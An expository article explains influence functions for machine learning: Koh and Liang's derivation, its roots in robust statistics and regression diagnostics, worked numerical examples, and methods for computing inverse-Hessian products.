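# Influence functions for neural networks: Koh and Liang's influence on the weights and the influence on the prediction

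## What an influence function measures

An influence function measures how fast a fitted quantity changes as one data point counts slightly more. The quantity may be an average, or it may be all the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Statisticians developed the idea around 1970 to measure how much one unusual observation could distort an estimate. Machine-learning researchers began using it widely decades later to find which training examples a model's prediction depends on.

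Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a fish as a dog, and its developer wants to know which training images caused the error. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how the prediction would change if a given training point z, an input x with its label y, had not been in the training set. The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing z, training the model again on the remaining points, and measuring the change in the prediction.

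Covering all n training points this way takes n + 1 training runs, so MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, would need 60,001. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, judge this impractical for the largest models even at the richest companies. Two runs on identical data can also end in different predictions, because the starting weights and the order of the examples differ, so a single comparison mixes that noise with the effect of removing z. Averaging over repeated runs helps, but the number of runs per training point grows at least as fast as 1/σ², where σ is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about four times as many runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe a design by Feldman and Zhang that takes less computation. It trains many models on random subsets of the data (they suggest 70% of it) and compares the models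 trained on z with those that were not. This still took 4,000 models on MNIST.

An influence function avoids the retraining altogether. It needs only the model already in hand, and a derivative.

### Loss, gradient and Hessian

The loss L(z, θ) is a number that scores how badly a model with weights θ does on the point z; smaller is better. The average training loss is its mean over the training set,

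R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ),

and training searches for the weights that make R as small as possible. Write θ̂ for those weights.

In a small example, we fit the model f(x) = θx, a line through the origin with a single weight θ, to the points (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). The loss on each point is half the squared error, ½(θx − y)², and the average training loss is lowest at θ̂ = 1.5.

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) contains the partial derivative of the loss on z with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. This model has one weight, so the gradient is the single number (θx − y)x. At θ = 1.5 it is 0.5 for the point (1, 1), −0.5 for (1, 2) and 0 for (2, 3). These sum to zero because θ = 1.5 minimizes the total loss. Lowering the weight would improve the fit to (1, 1) and worsen the fit to (1, 2) at the same rate. Counting (1, 2) a little more heavily would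 move the minimum to a higher weight.

How far up the weight moves depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the weights. Here there is only one weight, so H is a single number, the average of x², which is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The higher the curvature, the less the weight has to move to restore the balance.

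With many weights, the curvature of the loss can depend on the direction in which the weights move. Along a direction v it is vᵀHv, where H is the Hessian. If the curvature is positive in every direction, H is positive definite and has an inverse. Koh and Liang assume a positive definite Hessian when they derive their formula. A singular Hessian has no inverse, because some changes of the weights leave the loss flat to second order.

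Writing the same line with two weights, f(x) = (a + b)x, is enough to make the Hessian singular. Every pair with a + b = 1.5 fits the three points equally well, so raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change the fit. The Hessian is a two-by-two matrix with 2 in every entry, which has no inverse. The data determine the slope a + b but not a itself, so there is no definite answer to how a responds to the data. Real networks are usually in this position. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (Singh, Lucchi and colleagues, 2022) describes their Hessians as typically rank deficient, or singular.

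### The derivative with respect to the data

The general definition starts from a statistical functional T, a rule that turns a data distribution P into a number or a vector T(P), and does not involve losses or weights. The mean and the median are both statistical functionals. Training is one too, if we ignore its randomness, because it turns a distribution of examples into weights. *Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) treats a neural network's weights this way to put error bars on its predictions. For a data set of n points, P is the distribution that puts a mass of 1/n on each point.

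Now move a little mass towards a point z. Let δ_z be the distribution with all its mass at z, and form the mixture (1 − ε)P + ε δ_z, in which every point gives up a fraction ε of its mass and z receives the total. The influence function of T at z is the derivative

IF(z) = d/dε T((1 − ε)P + ε δ_z), taken at ε = 0.

Frank Hampel defined the influence function. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), he described it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator, viewed as a functional. It is an ordinary directional derivative, except that it varies a distribution.

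The numbers 1, 2 and 6 have a mean of 3. If we scale their weights by 1 − ε and add ε to the weight of the 6, the mean becomes (1 − ε)·3 + ε·6 = 3 + 3ε. The influence of the 6 on the mean is the coefficient of ε, which is 3. In general, a point's influence on the mean is its value minus the mean, so the influence is −2 for the 1 and −1 for the 2.

Removing a point corresponds to a negative ε. The 6 starts with a mass of 1/3, and the mixture gives it a mass of (1 − ε)/3 + ε, which is zero when ε = −1/2. In general, removing one of n points corresponds to ε = −1/(n − 1), and adding a new point to n existing ones corresponds to ε = 1/(n + 1). The predicted change in the mean from removing the 6 is 3 × (−1/2) = −1.5, which takes the mean from 3 to 1.5, the actual mean of 1 and 2. The prediction is exact because the mean is linear in P, so its slope at ε = 0 is its slope at every ε.

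The variance of 1, 2 and 6, the average squared distance from the mean, is 14/3, or about 4.67. Its influence function is (z − mean)² minus the variance, so the 6 has an influence of 9 − 14/3, about 4.33. Removing the 6 corresponds to ε = −1/2, and multiplying the influence by −1/2 gives a predicted variance of 2.5. The true variance of 1 and 2 is 0.25. The gap comes from a term −ε²(z − mean)², which the derivative leaves out and which equals −2.25 here. The error is this large because there are only three points. In a data set of a thousand, ε would be about −0.001, and for a point well away from the mean the missing term would be roughly a thousandth of the predicted change. This is the reason to hope that a derivative, which strictly concerns infinitesimal shifts, can approximate the effect of deleting a point.

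*Influence Functions for Machine Learning* (Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2014) describes the general version, the von Mises expansion, which extends the Taylor series from ordinary functions to functionals. The value of T at a nearby distribution Q is T(P), plus the average of the influence function over Q, plus a remainder. For smooth enough functionals, the remainder is of second order in the distance between the two distributions. The expansion can also include further terms, and Alaa and van der Schaar use a second-order influence function. For the variance, adding the second-order term makes the expansion exact.

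An influence function can miss the effect of deleting a point if the statistic doesn't change smoothly with the weights on the data. The median of 1, 2 and 6 stays at 2 when the weight on the 6 changes slightly, so the influence of the 6 is zero, yet deleting it moves the median to 1.5. This insensitivity also makes the median attractive when data contain errors. If the 6 is replaced by 600, the point's influence on the mean rises to 399, while its influence on the median remains zero.

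### The choice of quantity

The 6 therefore has an influence of 3 on the mean, about 4.33 on the variance and none on the median. An influence function always measures influence on a chosen quantity, so a phrase like "the most influential training point" is incomplete without that quantity.

For a trained model, an influence function can measure a training point's effect on the weights, the output at a fixed input, or the loss on a test example. Koh and Liang compute the influence on the loss from the influence on the weights. In the three-point example, the output at x is θx, so its influence function is x times that of the weight. A training point that moves the weight therefore has ten times as much effect on the output at x = 10 as at x = 1, and none at x = 0. The choice of quantity matters more in the two-weight version of the line, where the output has an influence function but the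 weights a and b do not.

Work on linear regression had already distinguished influence on the coefficients from influence on a prediction. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) introduced a measure, now known as Cook's distance, of how far the whole vector of fitted coefficients moves when one observation is deleted. The paper also pointed out that the analyst may care about something other than the coefficients themselves, and gave a version for any linear combination of them, including the predicted value at a chosen input. The two measures are closely related in linear regression. Relative to its standard error, the shift in the prediction is largest at the deleted observation's own input, so if the prediction there hardly moves, no other prediction moves much either, which is not guaranteed for a neural network.

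### From the jackknife to regression diagnostics

The version of the idea closest to later machine-learning practice comes from a June 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum, *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972). The jackknife, already a familiar way to judge how variable an estimate is, leaves out each observation in turn, recomputes the estimate, and combines the results. Jaeckel proposed instead giving the observation "only slightly less weight than the others" and taking the limit as the reduction in weight shrinks to zero. The aim was to calculate a standard error, not to trace an estimate back to particular observations. The sum of the squared influences, divided by n², where n is the number of observations, estimates the variance of the estimate. For the mean of 1, 2 and 6, this gives (4 + 1 + 9)/9, or about 1.56.

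Louis Jaeckel did not require the weights on the data to sum to one, which slightly changes the step size and can confuse readers of the later literature. Deleting the 6 now means lowering its weight by 1/3 and leaving the other weights unchanged. The derivative is still 3, but the step is −1/n instead of −1/(n − 1), so the predicted change in the mean is −1, while the true change is −1.5. The discrepancy shrinks as n grows. Koh and Liang use the 1/n step.

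The memorandum also covers estimates that solve an equation Σ h(Xᵢ, θ) = 0. The influence of an observation is then minus its own h, divided by the average derivative of h. If h is the gradient of a loss, that average derivative is the Hessian, and this is the one-weight case of the formula that machine learning adopted 45 years later. Jaeckel credits the term "influence curve" to work by Hampel from 1968, so the two lines of work were connected well before the 1974 paper. *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019) notes that statisticians call the curve computed from a sample either the empirical influence function or the infinitesimal jackknife. According to *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, by Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), it was long used mostly to prove theorems about large samples. Their paper supplies error bounds for finite samples.

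In regression the interest was more practical. Least squares is fragile: a single wild observation can drag the fitted coefficients arbitrarily far, and analysts wanted to know when this had happened to them. Deleting every observation in turn would seem to call for n + 1 regressions, but Cook used an algebraic identity that gives the exact answer from one fit. Deleting observation i lowers the coefficient vector by

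(XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ rᵢ / (1 − vᵢ),

where X is the matrix of inputs, rᵢ is the residual (the observed value minus the fitted one) and vᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ measures how unusual the input is. The infinitesimal approximation, with its 1/n step, is the same expression without the division by 1 − vᵢ. It therefore always understates the effect of a deletion, slightly for ordinary inputs and badly for extreme ones.

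One example in Cook's paper relates US employment to six economic variables over the 16 years from 1947 to 1962. Dropping 1951 moved the coefficients to the edge of their 35% confidence region. That was a far larger effect than dropping 1956, even though 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error.

*Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1980) extended the approach to groups of observations and tried it on data from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida, with 24 observations and 10 coefficients. Koh and Liang take their formula for the influence on the weights from Cook and Weisberg's later book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). Cook (1986) questioned the underlying theory, writing that the influence curve had been valuable for designing robust estimators but might be "more of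 a hindrance than a help" in diagnosing regressions.

At this scale, an approximation was convenient but not really necessary. Linear models had exact deletion formulas, and for other models an analyst could refit two dozen times or study the error term by hand. The Hessian of a regression with ten coefficients has only 100 entries, while the Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion.

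## Influence on the weights and, through them, on a test loss

Koh and Liang connect a training point z to a test loss through the trained weights. Giving z slightly more weight in training shifts the minimum of the training loss, which changes the trained weights. The weight influence of z is the rate at which they change per unit of extra weight on z. The loss influence is the corresponding rate of change in the loss on a test example. The loss influence follows from the weight influence by the chain rule, so most of the derivation concerns the weight influence.

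### Deriving the weight influence

To give z extra weight, add ε times its loss to the average training loss R. The new trained weights are

θ̂_ε = the θ that minimizes R(θ) + ε L(z, θ),

and at ε = 0 they are the original weights θ̂. The gradient of a differentiable function is zero at a minimum, so

∇R(θ̂_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂_ε) = 0.

For most models this equation has no closed-form solution. But if ε is small, θ̂_ε lies close to θ̂, and we can replace both gradients by their first-order expansions around θ̂. Writing Δ for the movement θ̂_ε − θ̂, this gives

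∇R(θ̂) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)] Δ ≈ 0,

where ∇²L(z, θ̂) is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on z alone.

The expansion requires a twice-differentiable loss, since H and ∇²L both consist of second derivatives. Logistic regression and networks built from smooth functions have such a loss. The book chapter *Influential Instances* points out that tree-based models such as random forests don't qualify, because they provide no gradient of the loss with respect to weights.

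If training has reached the minimum of R, then ∇R(θ̂) = 0 and the first term vanishes. If training stopped early, the term remains and adds a movement of about −H⁻¹∇R(θ̂), which does not depend on z. In the three-point example, stopping at θ = 1.45 instead of 1.5 leaves a gradient of −0.1, so the equation gives a movement of +0.05 even when ε is zero. Koh and Liang note that this extra movement is roughly the same for every training point.

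With the first term gone, we can solve for Δ by inverting the matrix in brackets:

Δ ≈ −ε [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)]⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The inverse exists for small ε if H is positive definite. The ε inside the brackets affects Δ only at order ε², so it disappears when we divide by ε and let ε shrink to zero. What remains is the weight influence:

dθ̂_ε/dε at ε = 0 is −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Multiplying the negative gradient by H⁻¹ shortens the movement of the weights in directions where the average training loss curves sharply and lengthens it where that loss is nearly flat.

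Koh and Liang also assume that R is strictly convex, and they treat this as equivalent to H being positive definite. Strict convexity ensures that R has at most one minimum, so "the trained weights" refers to a single set of weights, and a zero gradient is enough to identify it. But strict convexity doesn't ensure that H has an inverse. For example, θ⁴ is strictly convex, but its second derivative is zero at the minimum.

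*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) calls it a prevalent misconception that influence functions apply only to convex losses, and its appendix derives the formula from the implicit function theorem instead. Suppose the loss is twice continuously differentiable, its gradient at θ̂ is zero and its Hessian there is invertible. The theorem guarantees a unique smooth path of zero-gradient points through θ̂ as ε varies. If θ̂ is a local minimum, nearby points on the path are also local minima, and −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂) is the rate at which that minimum moves. A network retrained from new starting weights may end up in a different minimum, which the formula doesn't cover.

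### From a rate to a removal

For the point (1, 2), the gradient at θ = 1.5 is −0.5 and H is 2, so the weight influence is −(−0.5)/2 = 0.25. The exact minimum for any ε satisfies 2(θ − 1.5) + ε(θ − 2) = 0, which gives θ̂_ε = (3 + 2ε)/(2 + ε). At ε = 0.1 the exact weight is 1.5238, and the influence function estimate is 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 1.525.

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. Each point's loss is multiplied by 1/n in R, so this value cancels the term for z and leaves the sum of the other n − 1 losses divided by n rather than n − 1. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, note that this is a constant multiple of the average loss on the remaining points, so the same weights minimize both. The argument requires any penalty on large weights to be part of each point's loss, as it is in Koh and Liang.

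With n = 3, the predicted change in θ is 0.25 × (−1/3), or about −0.083. The exact formula gives θ = 1.4 at ε = −1/3, a change of −0.1.

In Hampel's form, the other points gain weight as z loses it, so the objective is (1 − ε)R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and removing z corresponds to ε = −1/(n − 1). The factor 1 − ε doesn't affect the derivative at ε = 0 because ∇R(θ̂) = 0, so the influence on the weights is 0.25 under either definition. In the example, Hampel's step is −1/2 and predicts a change of −0.125, which overestimates the size of the change, while Koh and Liang's step underestimates it.

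The sign can cause more confusion because papers define it differently. For Koh and Liang, a positive influence on θ means that θ rises when z gets more weight, so removing z lowers it. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) defines influence as the effect of dropping z and takes H from the summed loss instead of the average. Under that definition, the influence of (1, 2) on θ is −0.083, which doesn't need to be multiplied by 1/n. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* also defines the sign by down-weighting z. Before comparing influence scores from two papers, it helps to check the sign and scale that each paper's definition gives for (1, 2).

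The influence function estimates −0.083 instead of the exact −0.1 because it keeps the full Hessian, although removing (1, 2) also removes that point's contribution to the Hessian. Sun and Valaee first derive the removal formula with the reduced Hessian, H − (1/n)∇²L(z, θ̂), and replace it with H only when the removed fraction is small. In the example, the reduced Hessian is 2 − 1/3 = 5/3, and the predicted change becomes (1/3)(−0.5)/(5/3) = −0.1, which is exact because the loss is quadratic.

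This is the same correction as the division by 1 − vᵢ in Cook's formula for linear regression, where vᵢ is the observation's leverage. The leverage of (1, 2) is its x² divided by the sum of x² over all three points, or 1/6, and 0.083/(1 − 1/6) = 0.1. Leverages in an ordinary linear regression add up to the number of coefficients, so the average leverage is the number of coefficients divided by the number of points. The plain influence function should therefore be accurate when points far outnumber coefficients and inaccurate otherwise.

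Rubinstein and Hopkins found this pattern in logistic regression. The leverage of a training point x is p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x, where p is the predicted probability and H is the Hessian of the summed loss. They rescaled the influence by dividing it by one minus the leverage. To test both versions, they trained classifiers on features extracted from images, text and audio, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points, and refitted. The plain influence function typically underestimated the change, while the rescaled one came close to the refitted values. On a set of film reviews with 512 features each, the two versions agreed when there were many reviews, but the plain one became less accurate as the number of reviews fell. The two also agreed more closely under a strong penalty on large weights, because most of the Hessian then comes from the penalty and barely changes when data are removed.

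### From the weights to a test loss

The test loss depends on ε only through the weights, so the chain rule gives its rate of change as the gradient of the test loss multiplied by the weight influence:

dL(z_test, θ̂_ε)/dε at ε = 0 is −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

This is the loss influence. A negative value means that more weight on z lowers the test loss, so z is helpful for that test example and removing it should raise the loss. A positive value means z is harmful. Koh and Liang often plot the loss influence with its sign reversed, so helpful points appear positive.

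At the test point (4, 7), the model predicts 6, so the loss is 0.5 and its gradient with respect to θ is (6 − 7) × 4 = −4. The influence of (1, 2) on the weight is 0.25, so its influence on the test loss is −4 × 0.25 = −1.0. Multiplying by −1/3 gives the predicted effect of removing (1, 2), a rise in loss of 0.33. Refitting the model without (1, 2) gives θ = 1.4, a prediction of 5.6 and a loss of ½(5.6 − 7)² = 0.98, so the actual rise is 0.48.

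The same calculation for all three training points gives:

| Training point | Influence on θ | Change in θ on removal: predicted / true | Influence on the loss at (4, 7) | Change in that loss on removal: predicted / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.25 | +0.083 / +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.33 / −0.32 |
| (1, 2) | +0.25 | −0.083 / −0.1 | −1.0 | +0.33 / +0.48 |
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |

The prediction for (1, 1) is nearly perfect and the one for (1, 2) is off by almost a third, even though the error in θ is the same size for both. The loss influence underestimates the step in the weights and treats the test loss as linear in θ, although it curves upwards. For (1, 2), both errors make the predicted rise too small. With the true step, the linear estimate would be 0.40, and the curvature adds another 0.08. For (1, 1), the true step would give −0.40 and the curvature adds 0.08 back, so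 the errors nearly cancel. A close match between predicted and actual test losses is therefore weak evidence that the predicted weights are right.

Whether a training point is helpful depends on the test point. If the test label at x = 4 were 5 instead of 7, the gradient would be +4, so (1, 2) would be harmful and (1, 1) helpful. If the label were 6, the model would fit the test point exactly, so the gradient and every training point's influence on the loss would be zero. Removing (1, 2) would still lower the prediction by 0.4.

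A training point can also serve as its own test point. Its influence on its own loss is −∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), which is never positive when H is positive definite, so giving the point more weight lowers its loss or leaves it unchanged.

### The formula for logistic regression

Logistic regression is a convenient case for seeing what the loss influence depends on. With labels y of −1 or 1, the model assigns the label y a probability of σ(yθᵀx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Koh and Liang show that the loss influence is then

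−y_test y · σ(−y_test θᵀx_test) · σ(−yθᵀx) · x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x.

The product y_test y is 1 if the training and test labels agree and −1 if they differ. The factor σ(−y_test θᵀx_test) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label for the test example. It is the same for every training point, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

The factor σ(−yθᵀx) is the probability the model gives to the label other than the one recorded for the training point, so badly fitted points have more influence. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 99%, the factor is 0.01. If it gives that label only 10%, perhaps because someone mislabeled the example, the factor is 0.9, ninety times as large. Koh and Liang conclude that outliers can dominate the model's weights.

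An outlier in this sense is a point that the model fits badly, which may or may not have an unusual input. In the three-point example, (2, 3) has the most extreme input and a leverage of 2/3, and yet its influence is zero because the line passes through it. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, turn this observation into an identity. For squared error and logistic loss, the influence of a training point on a prediction equals the prediction's sensitivity to that point's label, multiplied by the point's residual. (They scale the weights so that removal is a change of −1, which absorbs the factor of 1/n.)

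To first order, then, deleting a point is equivalent to changing its label to the model's prediction. Changing the label of (1, 2) from 2 to 1.5 lowers θ by 0.083, exactly the amount the influence function predicts for deleting the point. If a point is already on the line, its label equals the prediction, so its influence is zero no matter how strongly the fit would respond to a different label.

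The last factor, x_testᵀH⁻¹x, compares the two inputs. Without the inverse Hessian, it would be the ordinary inner product x_test · x, a common measure of similarity. If all inputs have the same length, ranking training points from largest to smallest inner product also ranks them from nearest to farthest from the test example.

The Hessian here is the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the training points, where p is the predicted probability, plus the curvature of any penalty. Curvature is high in directions where the training inputs vary a lot, and moving the weights in such a direction would worsen the fit to many other points. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of z. In a spam filter with one weight for each word, if a word occurs in thousands of emails, removing one of them hardly moves its weight. If the word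 occurs in a single email, only the penalty constrains its weight after that email is removed. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, most of the resistance comes from points about which the model is uncertain.

Koh and Liang tested how much each factor matters by leaving out parts of the formula and recomputing the influence of the training images. They used a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, with a 7 as the test image. Without the training-loss factor, many images whose actual influence on the test loss was close to zero got high scores. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful and every training 1 harmful. This is because pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images can't be negative, and only the labels determine the sign. With the full formula, many of the harmful training images were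 7s.

A correctly labeled training example can be harmful because the weights compensate for one another. Suppose an image has only two pixels, which are usually bright together, so H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. A training 7 has x = (1, 0.2) and the test image, also a 7, has x = (0.2, 1). Their inner product is 0.4, so they count as mildly similar. But H⁻¹x for the training image is about (2.33, −1.67), so upweighting it raises the first pixel's weight and lowers the second's. These changes partly cancel on the other images, where both pixels are bright, so the fit to those images changes little. The test image depends mainly on the second pixel. Its x_testᵀH⁻¹x is −1.2, so its score for being a 7 falls, and the training image is harmful.

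An example with a different label can be helpful for the same reason. Koh and Liang also trained two classifiers to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each. One was a support vector machine that compares images by the distance between their pixels. The other was Inception v3, an image-recognition network, with all but its top layer frozen, which amounts to logistic regression on the network's features. They computed influence on a test image of a fish that both classifiers got right. In the support vector machine, influence fell with pixel distance, so a list of nearest neighbors would have been a fair guide to it. Nearby fish were mostly helpful and dogs mostly harmful. Such a list would not have been a fair guide to the Inception model, where both fish and dogs could be helpful or harmful, and a few of the most helpful training images were of dogs.

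### Changing a training point instead of removing it

The same derivation can show how the model would respond if a training input had been different. Let z = (x, y) and let z_δ = (x + δ, y) be the altered version. Koh and Liang move a weight of ε from z to z_δ, which adds ε L(z_δ, θ) − ε L(z, θ) to the training loss. The rate of change of the weights is then the weight influence of z_δ minus that of z. Moving the full 1/n replaces one point by the other, and the predicted change in the weights is

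−(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z_δ, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)].

The step here is +1/n because z_δ gains weight. One intermediate expression in Koh and Liang's paper has the opposite sign, but the formula that follows it is correct.

The change δ need not be small, since only ε has to be. The formula can therefore handle changes that are all or nothing, such as replacing a word in a sentence. If x is continuous and δ is small, the difference between the two gradients is approximately [∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂)]δ, where ∇ₓ∇L contains the derivatives of the gradient with respect to the input. The predicted change in a test loss becomes

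−(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂)] δ.

Everything to the left of δ forms a vector with one entry for each input feature. For a training image, each entry gives the effect on the test loss of brightening one pixel. The image affects the test loss most through the pixels with the largest entries, and an attacker would alter those pixels to spoil the prediction.

If the input of the point (1, 2) changes from 1 to 1.1, the gradient on that point goes from −0.5 to −0.385. The first formula then predicts a change in θ of −(1/3)(0.115)/2, or −0.0192. The small-δ version predicts −0.0167, and the actual change after refitting is −0.0185.

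Koh and Liang note that analogous equations hold for a change of label. For squared error, replacing y by y′ changes the gradient by −(y′ − y)x, so the predicted change in the weights is (1/n)H⁻¹x(y′ − y), which does not depend on the residual. Raising the label of (2, 3) from 3 to 4 moves θ by 0.333, twice as much as a unit change in either of the other labels, even though deleting the point would have no effect because its residual is zero.

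Loss influence and label sensitivity can thus rank the same training points very differently, and researchers have sometimes used one in place of the other. Geertsema and Geertsema cite, for example, Richardson and colleagues, who ranked training points by their influence on a measure of fairness and then flipped the labels of the highest-ranked ones.

Geertsema and Geertsema tested the difference on California house prices, using a data set that records every value above $500,000 as $500,001, which affects 965 of its 20,640 districts. They asked how a small neural network's predictions would change if those recorded values had been between 5% and 50% higher, and retrained the network from its existing weights to measure the actual change. They scored each method by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average change everywhere. The label-sensitivity formula scored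 between 0.98 and 1.00. Influence scores, used as if they measured label sensitivity, reached at most 0.27, because they scale each label change by how badly the model fitted that district.

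## How Koh and Liang computed influence and what they tested

The formula for the loss influence contains the inverse of the Hessian, H. With n training points and p weights, building H takes on the order of np² operations, and inverting it takes another p³. Logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits has 7,840 weights, so H has 61 million entries, which a single computer can handle. With a million weights, H would fill four terabytes at four bytes per entry, and inverting it would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Koh and Liang need only the product of the inverse with a vector, so they approximate that product without building H.

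### One solve per test point

The loss influence, −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂), multiplies a test gradient, an inverse Hessian and a training gradient. Starting with H⁻¹ and the training gradient gives the weight influence of z, and covering all n training points this way takes n expensive products. Starting from the test gradient gives

s_test = H⁻¹ ∇L(z_test, θ̂),

which doesn't depend on z. The loss influence of any training point is then −s_test · ∇L(z, θ̂), which costs one gradient and one dot product.

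For the test point (4, 7) in the three-point example, the test gradient is −4 and H is 2, so s_test is −2. The training gradients are 0.5, −0.5 and 0. Multiplying each by −s_test, which is 2, gives the same loss influences as before: 1.0, −1.0 and 0.

This order saves computation when there are few test points and many training points, as is usual. With one suspect training point and thousands of test points, computing the weight influence once and reusing it would take less computation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which traces the outputs of language models with up to 52 billion weights, lists the order of computation as one of the main advantages over retraining. At that scale, the training gradients become the bottleneck, because computing them for the whole training corpus takes as much computation as training the model did. The researchers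 searched only part of the corpus, and they compressed hundreds of test-side vectors to fit in memory so that they could use each training gradient with all of them.

### Products with the Hessian

Computing s_test means solving the equations Ht = v for t, where v is the test gradient. Some methods solve such equations using only products of H with vectors, and these products are cheap. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, starts from the fact that the Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The product Hv is therefore the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v:

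Hv = d/dr ∇R(θ + rv), taken at r = 0.

In the three-point example, ∇R(θ) is 2(θ − 1.5). Moving the weight from 1.5 to 1.5 + rv changes the gradient from 0 to 2rv, so its rate of change with respect to r is 2v, which equals Hv because H = 2.

Computing the gradient at two nearby points and dividing the difference by r only approximates the rate. A large r makes the approximation crude, and a small one loses precision because the computer subtracts two nearly identical vectors. Pearlmutter instead differentiates every step of the gradient calculation with respect to r, which gives the exact product in about the time of one gradient evaluation. With a million weights, the computer stores a few vectors of a million numbers instead of a trillion-entry matrix.

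### Conjugate gradients

The first solver that Koh and Liang use is the conjugate gradient method. If H is positive definite, H⁻¹v is the vector t that minimizes

½tᵀHt − vᵀt,

because the gradient of this expression, Ht − v, is zero exactly when Ht = v. The method minimizes along one direction after another, and it chooses the directions so that a later step never undoes an earlier one. Each step takes one product with H. With exact arithmetic, the method reaches the solution in at most p steps.

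Adding an intercept to the line in the three-point example gives the model two weights, f(x) = a + bx. The best fit is still a = 0 and b = 1.5, but the Hessian now has the rows (1, 4/3) and (4/3, 2). At the test point (4, 7), v is (−1, −4). Starting from zero, the first step gives (−0.39, −1.56) and the second gives (15, −12), which is the exact s_test.

With the exact s_test, the point (1, 2) has a loss influence of +1.5, so it is harmful. It was helpful in the model without an intercept, but here raising the left end of the line tilts it and lowers the prediction at x = 4. Stopping after one step would give −0.97, which has the wrong sign. This happens because the curvature is 2.92 in one direction and only 0.08 in the perpendicular direction. The first step mainly corrects s_test along the steep direction, but most of the exact s_test lies along the flat one.

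Running all p steps is rarely practical in larger problems. Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, trained deep networks with the method and found that it made good progress in far fewer steps. Every step still requires a pass through all n training points, because H is an average over them. Using a different small sample at each step would be faster, but Martens warns that the method doesn't work if the matrix changes while it runs. Each new direction relies on the products computed before it.

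### The stochastic recursion

For large data sets, Koh and Liang turn to a method that tolerates a changing matrix. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, developed it for training models and named it LiSSA. It rests on a series for the inverse. For a number h between 0 and 2,

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

The same series holds for a matrix whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 2. For a Hessian, the eigenvalues are the curvatures along a particular set of p perpendicular directions. Multiplying the series by v and building it up term by term gives the recursion

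sⱼ = v + (I − H)sⱼ₋₁, with s₀ = v.

In the three-point example, H is 2, at the edge of the permitted range, and the recursion alternates between −4 and 0 forever instead of converging. Scaling the loss down fixes this. With the loss at a quarter of its size, H is 0.5 and v is −1, and the recursion gives −1, −1.5, −1.75, −1.875, approaching −2. Scaling leaves s_test unchanged because H and v shrink by the same factor.

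So far this takes no less computation than conjugate gradients. Koh and Liang reduce the computation by replacing H at each step with the Hessian of a single training point drawn at random, which equals H on average. In the scaled example, a single point's Hessian is x²/4, or 0.25 for the two points at x = 1 and 1 for (2, 3). Drawing the three points in order takes the estimate from −1 to −1.75, then to −2.31, and back to −1. Over many steps the estimates average −2, but they keep fluctuating. Koh and Liang therefore run t steps, repeat the run r times and average the final values.

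Computing the influence of all training points on one test point takes on the order of np + rtp operations, which covers n training gradients and rt products with single-point Hessians. Koh and Liang report that this was significantly faster than conjugate gradients. Agarwal and colleagues show that the number of steps needed grows with the condition number, the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest. Their bound on the number of repeats grows with the square of the condition number, although a single run was often enough in their experiments. They worked with models such as logistic regression, where the product with a single-point Hessian has a simple form. Pearlmutter's method extends the recursion to neural networks.

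Neural networks often violate the condition on the eigenvalues. Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023) note in *Deeper Understanding of Black-box Predictions via Generalized Influence Functions* that the recursion frequently diverges on these networks. Scaling the loss down can bring eigenvalues above 2 into range, but negative eigenvalues stay negative. If an eigenvalue h is −0.1, then 1 − h is 1.1, and each term of the series is larger than the last. Scaling the loss down so that h is −0.01 slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

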